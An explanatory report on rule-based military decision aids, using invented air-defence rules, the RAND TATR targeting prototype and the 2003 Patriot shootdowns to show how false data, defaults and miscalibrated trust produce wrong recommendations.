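# Rule-Based Decision Aids in Military Use: Over-Reliance, Comparative Assessment and Checking the Data

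## What rule-based decision aids are and where armed forces use them

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that displays, analyses or recommends while a person makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades to watch for aircraft, choose weapons and plan supplies, and they now use it to propose what to attack. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts navigation apps and the recommendation engines of online shops as decision aids too. An officer can reject what an aid proposes, just as a driver can ignore the route on the screen. An autonomous weapon differs because, once somebody has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

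In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) keep the usual term "decision support" but warn that words like "support" and "assist" assume the software strengthens the person's role in the decision. They argue that in many cases it appears to weaken that role. It is therefore safer to read "aid" as describing where the software sits in the process, without assuming anything about its effect.

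### Rules, facts and learned models

A rule-based system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules, written by people, to stored facts. For example, a pharmacy's computer may have records showing that a patient is allergic to penicillin and that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. It may also have a rule that if a patient is allergic to a family of drugs and a doctor prescribes a drug from that family, it should show a warning. When a prescription for amoxicillin arrives for that patient, the program that applies the rules, called an inference engine, finds that both conditions hold and shows the warning to the pharmacist, who decides what to do.

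The rules, facts and program are separate, so the pharmacy can add a rule without changing the patient files, or correct a file without changing the rules. A "fact" here is a data item that the program treats as true, whether or not it is. Larger systems chain their rules, so that the conclusion of one serves as a fact for the next. Computer scientists also call this approach symbolic. Its classic form is the expert system, in which the rules capture what a human specialist knows.

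A learned model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing rules for it. They might give it thousands of satellite images in which people have labelled the missile launchers, and adjust its internal numbers until it labels new images much as those people would. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards.

The ICRC report contrasts rule-based programs with learned models by their predictability. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, whereas a learned model may give different outputs for the same or similar ones. Many image classifiers, however, do return the same score for the same picture once trained. Holland Michel raises a harder problem, which is that a user may be unable to tell why the model produced that score. He also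 cites a US Army laboratory's observation that the rule-based aids of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once their builders had added too many rules. Some features of a battlefield are hard to write as rules at all.

### How a decision on the use of force runs

Armed forces divide the path to an attack in different ways. The guide that the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide for students of targeting has six phases, and so does the air tasking cycle in the UK government's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations*, a short summary of NATO doctrine. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays a plainer account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. Leaving out the official vocabulary, the sequence for a planned attack is roughly this:

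1. A commander sets an aim and asks for options. Software plays little part at this point.
2. Intelligence staff collect information from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Aids search it, sort it and lay it out on a map.
3. Analysts identify what they have found. An aid may compare an object's signature with those of known types, or flag whatever departs from a normal pattern. The analysts build up a database of possible targets, which can run to thousands, and a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals.
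4. Staff check each nominated target. They examine the intelligence behind it (vetting), then ask whether striking it would fit the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (validation), and afterwards list and rank what remains. An aid can hold the records and do the ranking.
5. Specialists turn the list into a recommendation. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, planners estimate the harm to civilians, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Aids are thick on the ground here, since much of the work is calculation.
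6. The commander approves, changes or refuses the plan. The aid has had its say by now, and the decision belongs to a person.
7. Units carry out the attack while staff go on watching the target, because civilians may enter the area and the commander may have to call it off. Aids supply the live picture.
8. Analysts work out what the strike did, a phase that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) call combat assessment. Aids help to compare the scene before and after, and the findings may start the sequence again.

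The checks in the fourth step follow the order given in the US Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*: nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. Not every attack allows time for all of them. A planned campaign may take months to prepare, while the crew of an air-defence battery may have seconds. According to the ICRC report, when one program takes over several of the middle steps, the person who used to weigh each of them can be left to accept or reject a finished plan, though the number of approvals on paper may be unchanged.

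### The main uses

Five kinds of use account for most of what follows from these steps.

- Identifying aircraft in air defence: the aid combines sensor readings into a track, says what the object probably is, and may suggest a response.
- Proposing and ranking targets: the aid picks out candidates from imagery and records and puts them in order for a person to review.
- Estimating harm to civilians: the aid calculates the likely casualties and damage around a target for a given weapon.
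- Planning and logistics: the aid compares routes, schedules, stocks and courses of action.
- Early warning of attack: the aid alerts a headquarters to missiles, drones or aircraft that may be on their way.

Air defence shows most clearly how written rules get into a fighting system. Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships, is built around powerful radars. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, Aegis computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file and operators then select a weapon, all within seconds. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes a function that lets crews insert "doctrine" by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions to threats. Doctrine in this sense is a set of rules that people wrote before the threat appeared.

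Estimates of civilian harm work in a similar way. The user enters the weapon, the delivery method, the type of target and the civilians or civilian buildings nearby, and the program returns a score. In many modern forces, if the score is above a set threshold, the user must seek approval from a higher commander. This is an if-then rule whether software or a staff officer applies it. According to a 2009 Pentagon instruction quoted in the ICRC report, such tools cannot always account for a changing scene. For example, they may miss people walking or driving past the target.

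The time savings look largest in planning. The same report cites a 2003 study in which an aid for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. These ambitions are not new. *Expert system technology for the military*, a survey from the late 1980s, already covered allocating resources, identifying radar images, repairing electronic equipment, working out an adversary's position and intentions, and managing battles. It included an appendix on methods for reasoning with uncertain information, so the builders of the early systems knew that their facts might be unreliable.

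### What a present system contains

The US military now widely uses modern machine learning in the roles most directly tied to the use of force. In 2024, Holland Michel wrote that it had yet to come into wide use in such roles. The main US platform, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone video with machine-learning models. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the software company Palantir has since extended it to collate data from many sources and recommend combat moves. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US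 Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, also reports officials' claim that US forces used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran.

Maven is also used for much more than targeting. The Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, according to Terrill, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among its newer uses.

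Following one target through the system shows the mixture. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the steps. Data arrive from many feeds (179 at US Central Command in 2024). A learned model finds a vehicle in live drone video and draws a yellow box around it, and a person can check the label. The user then selects the vehicle as a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, subject to constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effects on the same screen.

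Public accounts do not show whether that ranking algorithm uses written formulas, learned weights or both. Its core is plausibly rule-based, because written formulas work well for time, distance and fuel, but this is an inference.

Language models, which engineers train on very large amounts of text, came later. They let people question Maven in ordinary words, which opened it to a far wider range of users (Al-Monitor, 2026). Sources disagree about how much more the models do. In March 2026, Defense One described Anthropic's Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate other modules but does not itself recommend targets. A former Maven technology chief, cited by CSIS, says the models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. Both accounts may be right, though helping to develop a course of action is close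 to recommending one.

The mixture in Maven also differs between users. Rozouvan and Barton report, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, that after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of its model, a Marine colonel said the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven at all. NATO has its own version, which combines language models with other generative AI and machine learning, according to an alliance statement quoted by Janes, a defence publisher. A claim about one user's version of Maven may therefore not apply to another's.

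All of these systems depend on stored records. To generate targets, Maven cross-references several kinds of source, and Defense One gives the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases as an example. The encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* describes blue outlines on the display that mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, and an "ontology layer" that puts data from different sources into standard categories. Those categories closely resemble the facts in an old expert system. A vision model may easily find a building in an image, but often only a record can show whether it is a barracks or a school, and a language model that retrieves the record will repeat whatever it contains. An outdated record apparently put a girls' school in Minab, Iran, among the targets that US forces struck in 2026.

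CSIS judges that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour, but its evidence is mostly about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS gives no error rate for this comparison, and Defense One concludes from Minab that targets had been selected faster than the data was checked.

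An officer using such an aid has to judge how far to trust the software and how far to trust the data fed into it, and the two judgements need different evidence. On the software, CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises commanders to ask whether the task is one for which the aid has a clear and well-understood scope, and warns that learned models are prone to fail in settings unlike their training data. Gaps in sensor coverage or enemy deception can distort the data, which may also be old. Neither the software nor the data can make up for a fault in the other, whether that is a bad record or a rule that does not fit the case.

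## How a rule-based aid reaches a recommendation, and how a false fact passes through it

A rule-based aid works in rounds. In each round, it compares the conditions of every rule with the stored facts, applies the rules whose conditions hold, and stores their conclusions as new facts. It stops when a round adds nothing new. It also keeps a rule trace, a list of the facts and rules that led to each conclusion.

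Five invented rules for a warship's air-defence aid are enough to show this:

1. If the aircraft is sending a civilian transponder code and is inside a published air corridor, its identity is civil.
2. If the aircraft is closing on the ship, descending and flying faster than 300 knots, it is on an attack profile.
3. If the aircraft is on an attack profile, its identity is hostile.
4. If the identity is hostile and the aircraft is within 20 nautical miles, recommend engaging it.
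5. If the identity is civil, recommend watching it without engaging.

A transponder is an aircraft radio that replies with an identifying code when it receives a signal from the ground or a ship. Real procedures are far more careful than these rules and include radio warnings to the pilot, but the reasoning works the same way.

### One airliner, three sets of data

Suppose an airliner is descending towards a coastal airport and its route passes over the ship. The airliner is 18 nautical miles away, flying at 340 knots inside its corridor and sending a civilian code. In the first round the conditions of rules 1 and 2 hold, so the aid stores two new facts, that the aircraft is civil and that it is on an attack profile. In the second round, through chaining, the attack profile satisfies rule 3, which would make the aircraft hostile.

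Rules 1 and 3 now give the same aircraft different identities. Engineers call the method of choosing between them conflict resolution. Here the programmers have ranked rule 1 above rule 3, because airliners also descend quickly. The identity stays civil, rule 5 applies, and the aid recommends watching. Other aids apply the rule with the most conditions, the rule that relies on the newest facts, or the first rule in the list. If this aid used the rule with the newest facts, it would apply rule 3, because it stored the attack profile a round later than the transponder code. It would then recommend engaging an airliner even though all its data were correct.

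Now suppose that the ship's navigation system develops a fault and places the ship four miles north of its true position. The radar still measures the airliner's distance and direction from the ship correctly, but the aid adds them to the wrong starting point. The airliner therefore appears four miles too far north, outside its corridor. The trace now runs as follows:

- Rule 1 does not apply, because the aircraft is outside the corridor.
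- Rule 2 applies, because the aircraft is closing and descending at 340 knots. It is on an attack profile.
- Rule 3 applies, because the aircraft is on an attack profile. Its identity is hostile.
- Rule 4 applies, because a hostile aircraft is 18 miles away. The aid recommends engaging it.

In the third case the navigation system works, but the airliner's reply reaches the ship at the same moment as another aircraft's, and the receiver can read neither. The "civilian code" field can hold only "yes" or "no", and the programmers made "no" its default value, which the program uses until a readable reply arrives. Rule 1 fails again, this time because the ship has no readable reply, and the remaining rules lead to the same recommendation.

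| | Correct data | Wrong position | Missing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian code | yes | yes | "no" by default |
| Inside the corridor | yes | "no" (false) | yes |
| Closing, descending, 340 knots | yes | yes | yes |
| Rule 1 | civil | does not apply | does not apply |
| Rule 2 | attack profile | attack profile | attack profile |
| Rule 3 | rule 1 outranks it | hostile | hostile |
| Recommendation | watch | engage | engage |

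Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In both faulty cases, each step follows from the rules and the stored facts, so a checker who reviews the reasoning line by line will find nothing to correct. Rule 3 is only a rule of thumb. It is safe for airliners as long as rule 1 catches them first, and a single false entry removes that protection. The airliner example is invented, but US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

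The missing reply causes harm because the program treats anything it has no record of as false. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption. It works well for a railway timetable, where an unlisted train does not run, but badly for a receiver, because silence may mean that the aircraft sent nothing or that the ship did not pick up the signal. A third value, "unknown", would separate the two cases, provided that somebody also wrote a rule for handling it.

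A second ship with a working navigation system would apply the same five rules to the same airliner and recommend watching it. In *Modeling the Acquisition and Representation of Knowledge for Distributed Tactical Decision Making*, Hamill and Stewart (1986) argued that shared naval doctrine fails to coordinate commanders to the extent that they have different knowledge about whether its conditions are met. They added that the problem grows as doctrine expands to cover more conditions, because more then depends on what each commander believes those conditions to be.

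### Thresholds and certainty scores

Rule 2 contains a threshold, a number at which a rule starts to apply. An aircraft can be on an attack profile at 301 knots but not at 299. Near the threshold, an error of two knots can therefore change the result, while an error of 30 knots in the airliner's speed of 340 would not. How accurate a reading must be depends on how close it is to the nearest threshold.

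Many aids attach a number to each fact to show how certain it is. *Expert system technology for the military* covers three families of methods for doing this: certainty factors, Dempster-Shafer theory and fuzzy sets.

With certainty factors, engineers assign a number to each fact and another to each rule, and the program multiplies them. If a fact has certainty 0.8 and the rule has strength 0.9, the conclusion gets 0.72. When a second rule supports the same conclusion with certainty *y*, the usual formula combines it with the first value *x* to give *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). If *y* is 0.5, the certainty rises from 0.72 to 0.86. The formula makes sense only if the two rules draw on separate evidence. If both depend on the same radar reading, the program counts that reading twice.

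Dempster-Shafer theory lets a program leave part of its belief uncommitted. If an aircraft sends no transponder reply, the aid could put 0.3 on "hostile" and 0.7 on "either civil or hostile". With ordinary probabilities, it would have to divide the 0.7 between the two. Fuzzy sets replace sharp thresholds with degrees of membership. An aircraft at 290 knots might count as "fast" to a degree of 0.8, so a small change in speed produces a small change in the result.

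All three methods help only if somebody has noticed the uncertainty and entered it. They would not have helped with the faulty navigation system, which reported the wrong position with no indication that it might be wrong. The aid must also still turn its score into a recommendation, which usually means applying a threshold again.

### The Tactical Air Target Recommender

In the early 1980s the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, built a prototype expert system called the Tactical Air Target Recommender (TATR) to help Air Force planners choose which targets to bomb on enemy airfields. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it. *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting* (Callero, Gorlin and colleagues, 1981) explains that RAND chose this job because the Air Force had no standard approach to targeting and because what the planners (known as targeteers)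 knew was hard to turn into an ordinary program. The project set out to test whether an expert system would improve targeting.

*TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) describes the final version of the aid, which had three tasks. It ranked enemy airfields, chose which parts of each airfield to attack (such as fuel tanks, munitions stores or maintenance shelters), and identified aircraft and weapons that would be effective against them. It ranked airfields by how many sorties (flights by a single aircraft) an attack would prevent. To work this out, it looked for the resource that most limited the airfield's sorties. If an airfield had enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, maintenance for 150 and fuel for 100, its capability was 100 sorties, because fuel was the limit.

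The rules came from long discussions with experienced Air Force targeteers. The RAND team wrote down the targeteers' rules of thumb, revised the wording with them until they largely agreed, and only then programmed the rules. The programming language, ROSIE, resembled English closely enough for a targeteer to read the rules. One rule rated parked aircraft as a target. If more than 25% of the aircraft stood in the open, the rating was "excellent"; above 20% it was "very good", above 15% it was "good", and the default was "unrecommended".

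TATR's menus let targeteers add or delete airfields, choose other weapons, try attacks on different parts of an airfield, and edit the data and the rules. In a sample session, the program proposed attacking five parts of one airfield with 24 aircraft to prevent 402 sorties. The user tried attacking three parts with 16 aircraft, found that this would still prevent 387 sorties, and chose the smaller attack. TATR kept limits from higher authority, such as rules of engagement, in a separate policy file. Targeteers had no authority to alter this file, but according to Callero and colleagues this restriction was procedural. The menu for editing rules gave access to every set of rules in the program.

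An earlier version shows how a default could travel through the whole chain. Callero, Jamison and Waterman (1982), in *TATR*, printed the transcript of a sample run in which the program planned an attack on the above-ground fuel tanks at Parchim, an airfield in East Germany. The program then asked for a report on the strike and the user entered none. What followed was this:

1. With no report, the program assumed that the strike had gone as planned, and estimated a 0.75 probability that it had destroyed the tanks.
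2. A rule treated any target with a probability of 0.7 or more as destroyed, so the program set the status of the tanks to 0.
3. The status of an airfield was that of its worst-damaged part, so Parchim's status also became 0.
4. The program calculated each airfield's threat by multiplying the number of aircraft there by their value, a distance factor and the airfield's status. Parchim's threat fell from 1,728 to 0.
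5. The next day Parchim, which had headed the target list, was no longer on it.

The transcript shows 117 aircraft at Parchim and four underground fuel stores that nobody had attacked. The program also estimated a one-in-four chance that the tanks had survived. If bad weather had kept the bombers on the ground and nobody had entered a report, the result would have been the same. Both the rules and the facts were at fault, since a rule should not treat an airfield as harmless because one of its fuel supplies is gone. The 1984 version dropped the all-or-nothing step and reduced a target's status in proportion to the expected damage, but it kept the assumption that unreported strikes had succeeded.

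Selected targeteers tested TATR mainly by using it on airfield data from an unclassified Air Force exercise, and their comments led to new rules. In the 1982 note, Callero and colleagues wrote that the targeteers who had reviewed it generally agreed with the approach. Callero and colleagues themselves doubted that the numerical relationships, which were very simple, represented real situations well, and thought the emphasis on numbers might overstate anyone's ability to obtain valid figures about an enemy. The final report describes no trial that compared TATR's plans with those of unaided targeteers, so the 1981 question of whether such a system would improve targeting had no measured answer.

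TATR was still a prototype when the project ended. To put it into service, the Air Force would have had to connect it to its working databases and weapons-effects programs. Its rules did not cover escort aircraft or attacks on air defences. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, reported that most expert systems existed only as prototypes, and quoted an Army general as saying in late 1985, "It hasn't done anything for us yet."

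Some got further, including the Tactical Expert Mission Planner, or TEMPLAR, which helped to write the order that assigns the next day's missions to every air unit in a theatre. Its developers, Siska, Press and Lipinski, reported in *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)* in January 1990 that it had almost 350,000 lines of code and that one of the three installed copies was at an operational headquarters, that of the Ninth Air Force in South Carolina. Planners there had previously done most of this work by hand, with two spreadsheets. In TEMPLAR the user and the program filled in the same forms. The program could revise its own entries but treated whatever the user had typed as "sacrosanct". This stopped the software from overruling the planner, but it also let a typing mistake survive each new round of planning.

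Large expert systems that tried to hold a whole profession's knowledge went out of fashion, partly because they were hard to maintain. Written rules remained in use inside larger systems such as Aegis and in the tools that estimate civilian harm. TATR is useful today mainly because RAND published its rules and transcripts, which armed forces seldom do for a system in service.

### When the rules are at fault

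So far most of the trouble has come from false facts. A rule-based aid can also go wrong on perfect data, in several ways.

The first is that nobody wrote a rule for the situation. Marsh quotes Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, who wrote that such a system cannot deal with an input that is not explicitly represented in it, however much the input may resemble earlier ones. An officer who meets a new type of aircraft can reason from similar types, but a rule-based system cannot.

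When no rule covers a case, the result depends on the aid's default. The 1982 version of TATR checked whether a type of aircraft was allowed to attack a given airfield. Two rules listed prohibitions and a third permitted everything else, so they would have allowed a new type of aircraft that the prohibitions did not cover. An extract from the 1984 version, which serves much the same purpose, lists the permitted weapons for each kind of target and refuses any kind of target not on the list. Neither default is right for every purpose, because refusing an unrecognised case may leave a ship undefended, while permitting it may approve an attack that nobody considered.

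Rules can also contradict each other, as rules 1 and 3 do. Ranking the rules makes a contradiction harmless, or at least makes its result predictable. If the rules are unranked, the result may depend on the order in which the programmers typed them, and a later edit meant only to tidy the list could change the aid's recommendation.

Shadowing is harder to notice. Suppose a programmer adds a sixth rule to the ship's aid, at the bottom of the ranking: if an aircraft sends the emergency code while descending towards the ship at more than 300 knots, its identity is "in distress". Every aircraft that meets these conditions also meets those of rule 2, and therefore those of rule 3, which ranks above the new rule. The new rule can never change an identity. Anyone who reads the list will see a rule for aircraft in distress, but the aid behaves as if that rule did not exist.

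Finally, a rule can become unreliable when conditions change. The 300-knot threshold makes sense for jets, but a propeller-driven attack drone flying at about 100 knots would never meet it. The aid would therefore never classify the drone as being on an attack profile, however accurately the radar measured its speed. Rule 1 works only if no military aircraft send civilian codes and the published corridors are still open. Both conditions may hold in peacetime but fail in the first week of a war. McCown thought specialists would have to update the rules continuously to keep up with such changes, which he called unacceptable in a rapidly changing world.

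Facts that programmers write into the rules also go out of date. One of TATR's rules calculated how many aircraft an attack on hardened shelters would destroy. It used 0.75 as the chance of finding aircraft in a shelter and assumed two aircraft per shelter. The database also had an entry of 0.75 for what appears to be the same quantity. If an intelligence officer had corrected that entry, the rule as printed would still have used the old number. A check of the data therefore has to include the numbers in the rules.

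### Testing the rules for gaps and contradictions

A tester can find some of these faults without any aircraft or data by listing every possible combination of conditions and checking the rules' output for each. The five rules of the ship's aid depend on four yes-or-no questions: whether the aircraft is sending a civilian code, whether it is in the corridor, whether it is on an attack profile and whether it is within 20 miles. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

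In four of the 16 combinations the aid recommends watching, in three it recommends engaging, and in the other nine it recommends nothing. Six of those nine involve aircraft that get no identity, and three involve hostile aircraft more than 20 miles away. A rule that alerts the operator whenever no other recommendation applies would close these gaps. Rules 1 and 3 both hold in two of the listed combinations, and the tester can confirm that the ranking determines which one takes precedence. A similar search finds shadowed rules, which never determine the result in any row, rules that can never apply because no sensor or other rule supplies one of their conditions, and chains of rules that lead back to their starting point.

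Testers cannot list every combination of answers for a larger rule base, because each further yes-or-no question doubles the number. Ten questions give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. The 1984 version of TATR usually held 80 or more assertions about each airfield. Even if each had been a yes or no, there would have been more than a trillion trillion combinations. Testers therefore compare rules in pairs, test the program in parts and run chosen cases for which specialists have worked out the right answer in advance. Those cases can reveal a bad rule that leaves no gap and contradicts no other rule, such as the one that set Parchim's threat to zero.

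With the extra rule in place, the ship's aid passes the test because each of the 16 combinations leads to exactly one recommendation. The airliner with the wrong position is sending a civilian code, appears to be outside the corridor, is on an attack profile and is within 20 miles, and the recommendation for that combination is to engage. The test does not compare these inputs with the real aircraft, so it cannot reveal that the airliner belongs in a different row of the table.

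The missing reply goes undetected for a related reason. A tester who allows only "yes" and "no" will never examine what the aid does when an answer is unknown. If each of the four questions can also be answered "unknown", there are 81 combinations, and the original rules do not cover the 65 that contain an unknown. Testing all 81 would have revealed this gap before the ship sailed.

Developers of the period sometimes acknowledged how little their testing proved. *ACMS* (Lekey, 1990), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis on an expert database for air combat, includes a disclaimer that effort had gone into removing errors of logic, but users could not consider the program validated.

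### What the trace gives a checker

A rule trace shows a checker which facts a recommendation depends on. In the example of the wrong position, an officer who reads the first line can ask another ship whether the aircraft is really outside the corridor. The officer can also change that entry to "yes" and run the rules again. The recommendation then changes from engaging to watching, which shows that the position should be checked first.

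A learned model that labelled the same aircraft hostile would return a label and perhaps a score, but no such list. Engineers can estimate afterwards which parts of the input most influenced the score, whereas a trace records the steps the program took. The trace makes a rule-based recommendation easier to check, but it does not show that rules are more accurate, which has to be measured. In a system that combines rules with a learned model, the model may supply the "fact" that a vehicle is a missile launcher. The trace then starts from that label and does not show how the model arrived at it.

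Many traces also list only the rules that applied. In both faulty cases, the error prevented rule 1 from applying, so such a trace would begin with the attack profile and omit both the corridor and the missing reply. A checker also needs to see which rules did not apply and why. TATR could provide some of this information by printing a message that explained why it had ruled out an aircraft for an attack.

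TATR also let users choose how much of its running commentary to see, on a scale from 1 to 10. The default, 9, printed considerable detail, while 1 printed results with no explanation. In the sample run, the commentary described the status of the fuel tanks at Parchim as "assumed" and that of the tanks at another airfield, for which the user had entered a report, as "observed". But on the following day the program printed Parchim's threat as 0 in the same form as the other airfields' figures, without indicating that this zero rested on an assumption.

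Even a complete trace can only repeat what is in the database. In the same run, TATR excluded the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, from a strike on the airfield at Falkenberg and displayed the reason, a distance of more than 60 nautical miles. The stored distance was 80. If the true distance had been 50 and someone had typed 80 by mistake, the displayed reason would have been the same.

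## What over-reliance is and what it is not

Over-reliance means giving an aid's output more weight than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Reliance is calibrated when an officer's trust rises and falls with the aid's actual reliability. An officer can fail at this by believing a poor recommendation or by dismissing a good one. Even after reading the rule trace, an officer deciding how much weight to give a recommendation needs to know how often the aid is right in similar conditions, how often a person would be right without it, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

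### How much belief an alarm deserves

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft fly past a ship and 10 of them are hostile. The ship's decision aid flags 9 of those 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms are correct, so an officer who hears one should put the chance that the aircraft is hostile at about 15%.

By most measures this is a good aid. It classifies 95% of the aircraft correctly, and only one of the roughly 940 aircraft it leaves unflagged is hostile. Most of its alarms are still false, because hostile aircraft are rare. Statisticians call the hostile share of the traffic the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 aircraft were hostile, the same aid would flag 90 of them and 45 others, and 67% of its alarms would be true. If only one were hostile, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be true. A crew that moves from a war zone to a busy civilian air route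 should therefore trust alarms from the same software less.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer and makes it easy to add evidence. Before the alarm, the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A hostile aircraft is 18 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the alarm (90% against 5%), so the alarm raises the odds to 18 to 99, a chance of about 15%. An equally good alarm from an independent source would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the chance to 77%.

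The operator's own judgement belongs in the calculation in the same way. Suppose an operator working alone would spot 7 of the 10 hostile aircraft and wrongly suspect 10% of the rest. The aid is better on both counts. But if the aid flags an aircraft and the operator, judging independently, thinks it harmless, the chance that it is hostile falls from 15% to about 6%. An officer who ignores the operator because the software is more accurate loses useful evidence.

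Whether to fire at a flagged aircraft that has a 15% chance of being hostile depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Firing at every flagged aircraft would destroy about 5.5 harmless aircraft for each hostile one, which makes sense only if letting a hostile aircraft through is more than 5.5 times as bad as shooting down a harmless one. A captain who judged it ten times as bad could fire on an alarm that was probably false without over-relying on the aid, provided the captain knew how likely the alarm was to be false. The captain can usually also check again by making a radio call or glancing at another display. This takes only seconds, but the delay matters more when the aircraft is 10 miles away than when it is 40.

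Trust in an aid can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose an aid's alarms are true 95% of the time over the open ocean and 65% of the time near an airport, and half the alarms come from each place. An officer who treats every alarm as 80% likely to be true is right on average, but trusts the aid too little over the ocean and too much near the airport.

### Terms that overlap

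Writers often use several related terms as if they meant the same thing. The ship's air-defence aid can illustrate each of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Using an aid's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information | The officer sees "hostile" and never looks at the altitude |
| Complacency in monitoring | Checking the aid less often than its error rate calls for | For a week nobody compares the ship's stored position with another source |
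| Error of commission | Acting on an aid's wrong advice | The officer fires at an airliner that the aid has labelled hostile |
| Error of omission | Failing to act because the aid gave no alert | A drone flies too slowly to trigger any rule, and nobody looks for it |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting advice that deserves to be followed | After one false alarm, the officer ignores a well-supported one |
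| Obedience to a procedure | Trusting the aid because orders require it | Standing orders tell the crew to fire at any track with a certain label |
| Reasonable trust that turned out badly | Giving the output the right weight and being unlucky | The officer makes every check that time allows, and the aid is still wrong |

Automation bias and complacency describe how a person works, while commission and omission describe errors that may result. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the two errors as the usual forms of automation bias. It helps to distinguish the way of working from the errors, because an officer can act on wrong advice after checking it carefully, and a complacent crew can go for months without an accident if the aid happens to be right.

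A more recent article, *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), gives a definition closer to the standard used here. It says that people with automation bias monitor less than the technology's accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. It adds that people without this bias are not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply be using the aid as intended. It makes an exception for procedures that instruct operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. In that case, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

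To choose between these terms after an accident, an investigator has to establish what information the operators could have consulted, whether they did, and what their orders required. Official inquiries established much of this in two well-known cases.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides its own missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and a US fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. A battery also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

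The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The software classified missiles by programmed criteria such as flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they drew on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

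Armed forces exchange these signals through transponders, in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery queried the Tornado and received no reply. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, but it had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault, so nobody had reason to suspect one.

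The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They also lacked a wide view of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

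US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence. Caplin (2004), then a UK defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft. The Board of Inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but judged them not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

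The crew made an error of commission, since they acted on a wrong label. The evidence that they showed automation bias as individuals is weaker, because they queried the track, had only a minute, and had little else to consult. Their conduct fits obedience to a procedure that required them to trust the label. The over-reliance was in the arrangement, which combined very broad criteria with a habit of firing early and little practice with false alarms. It therefore gave the label more weight than its reliability justified, whoever was on duty.

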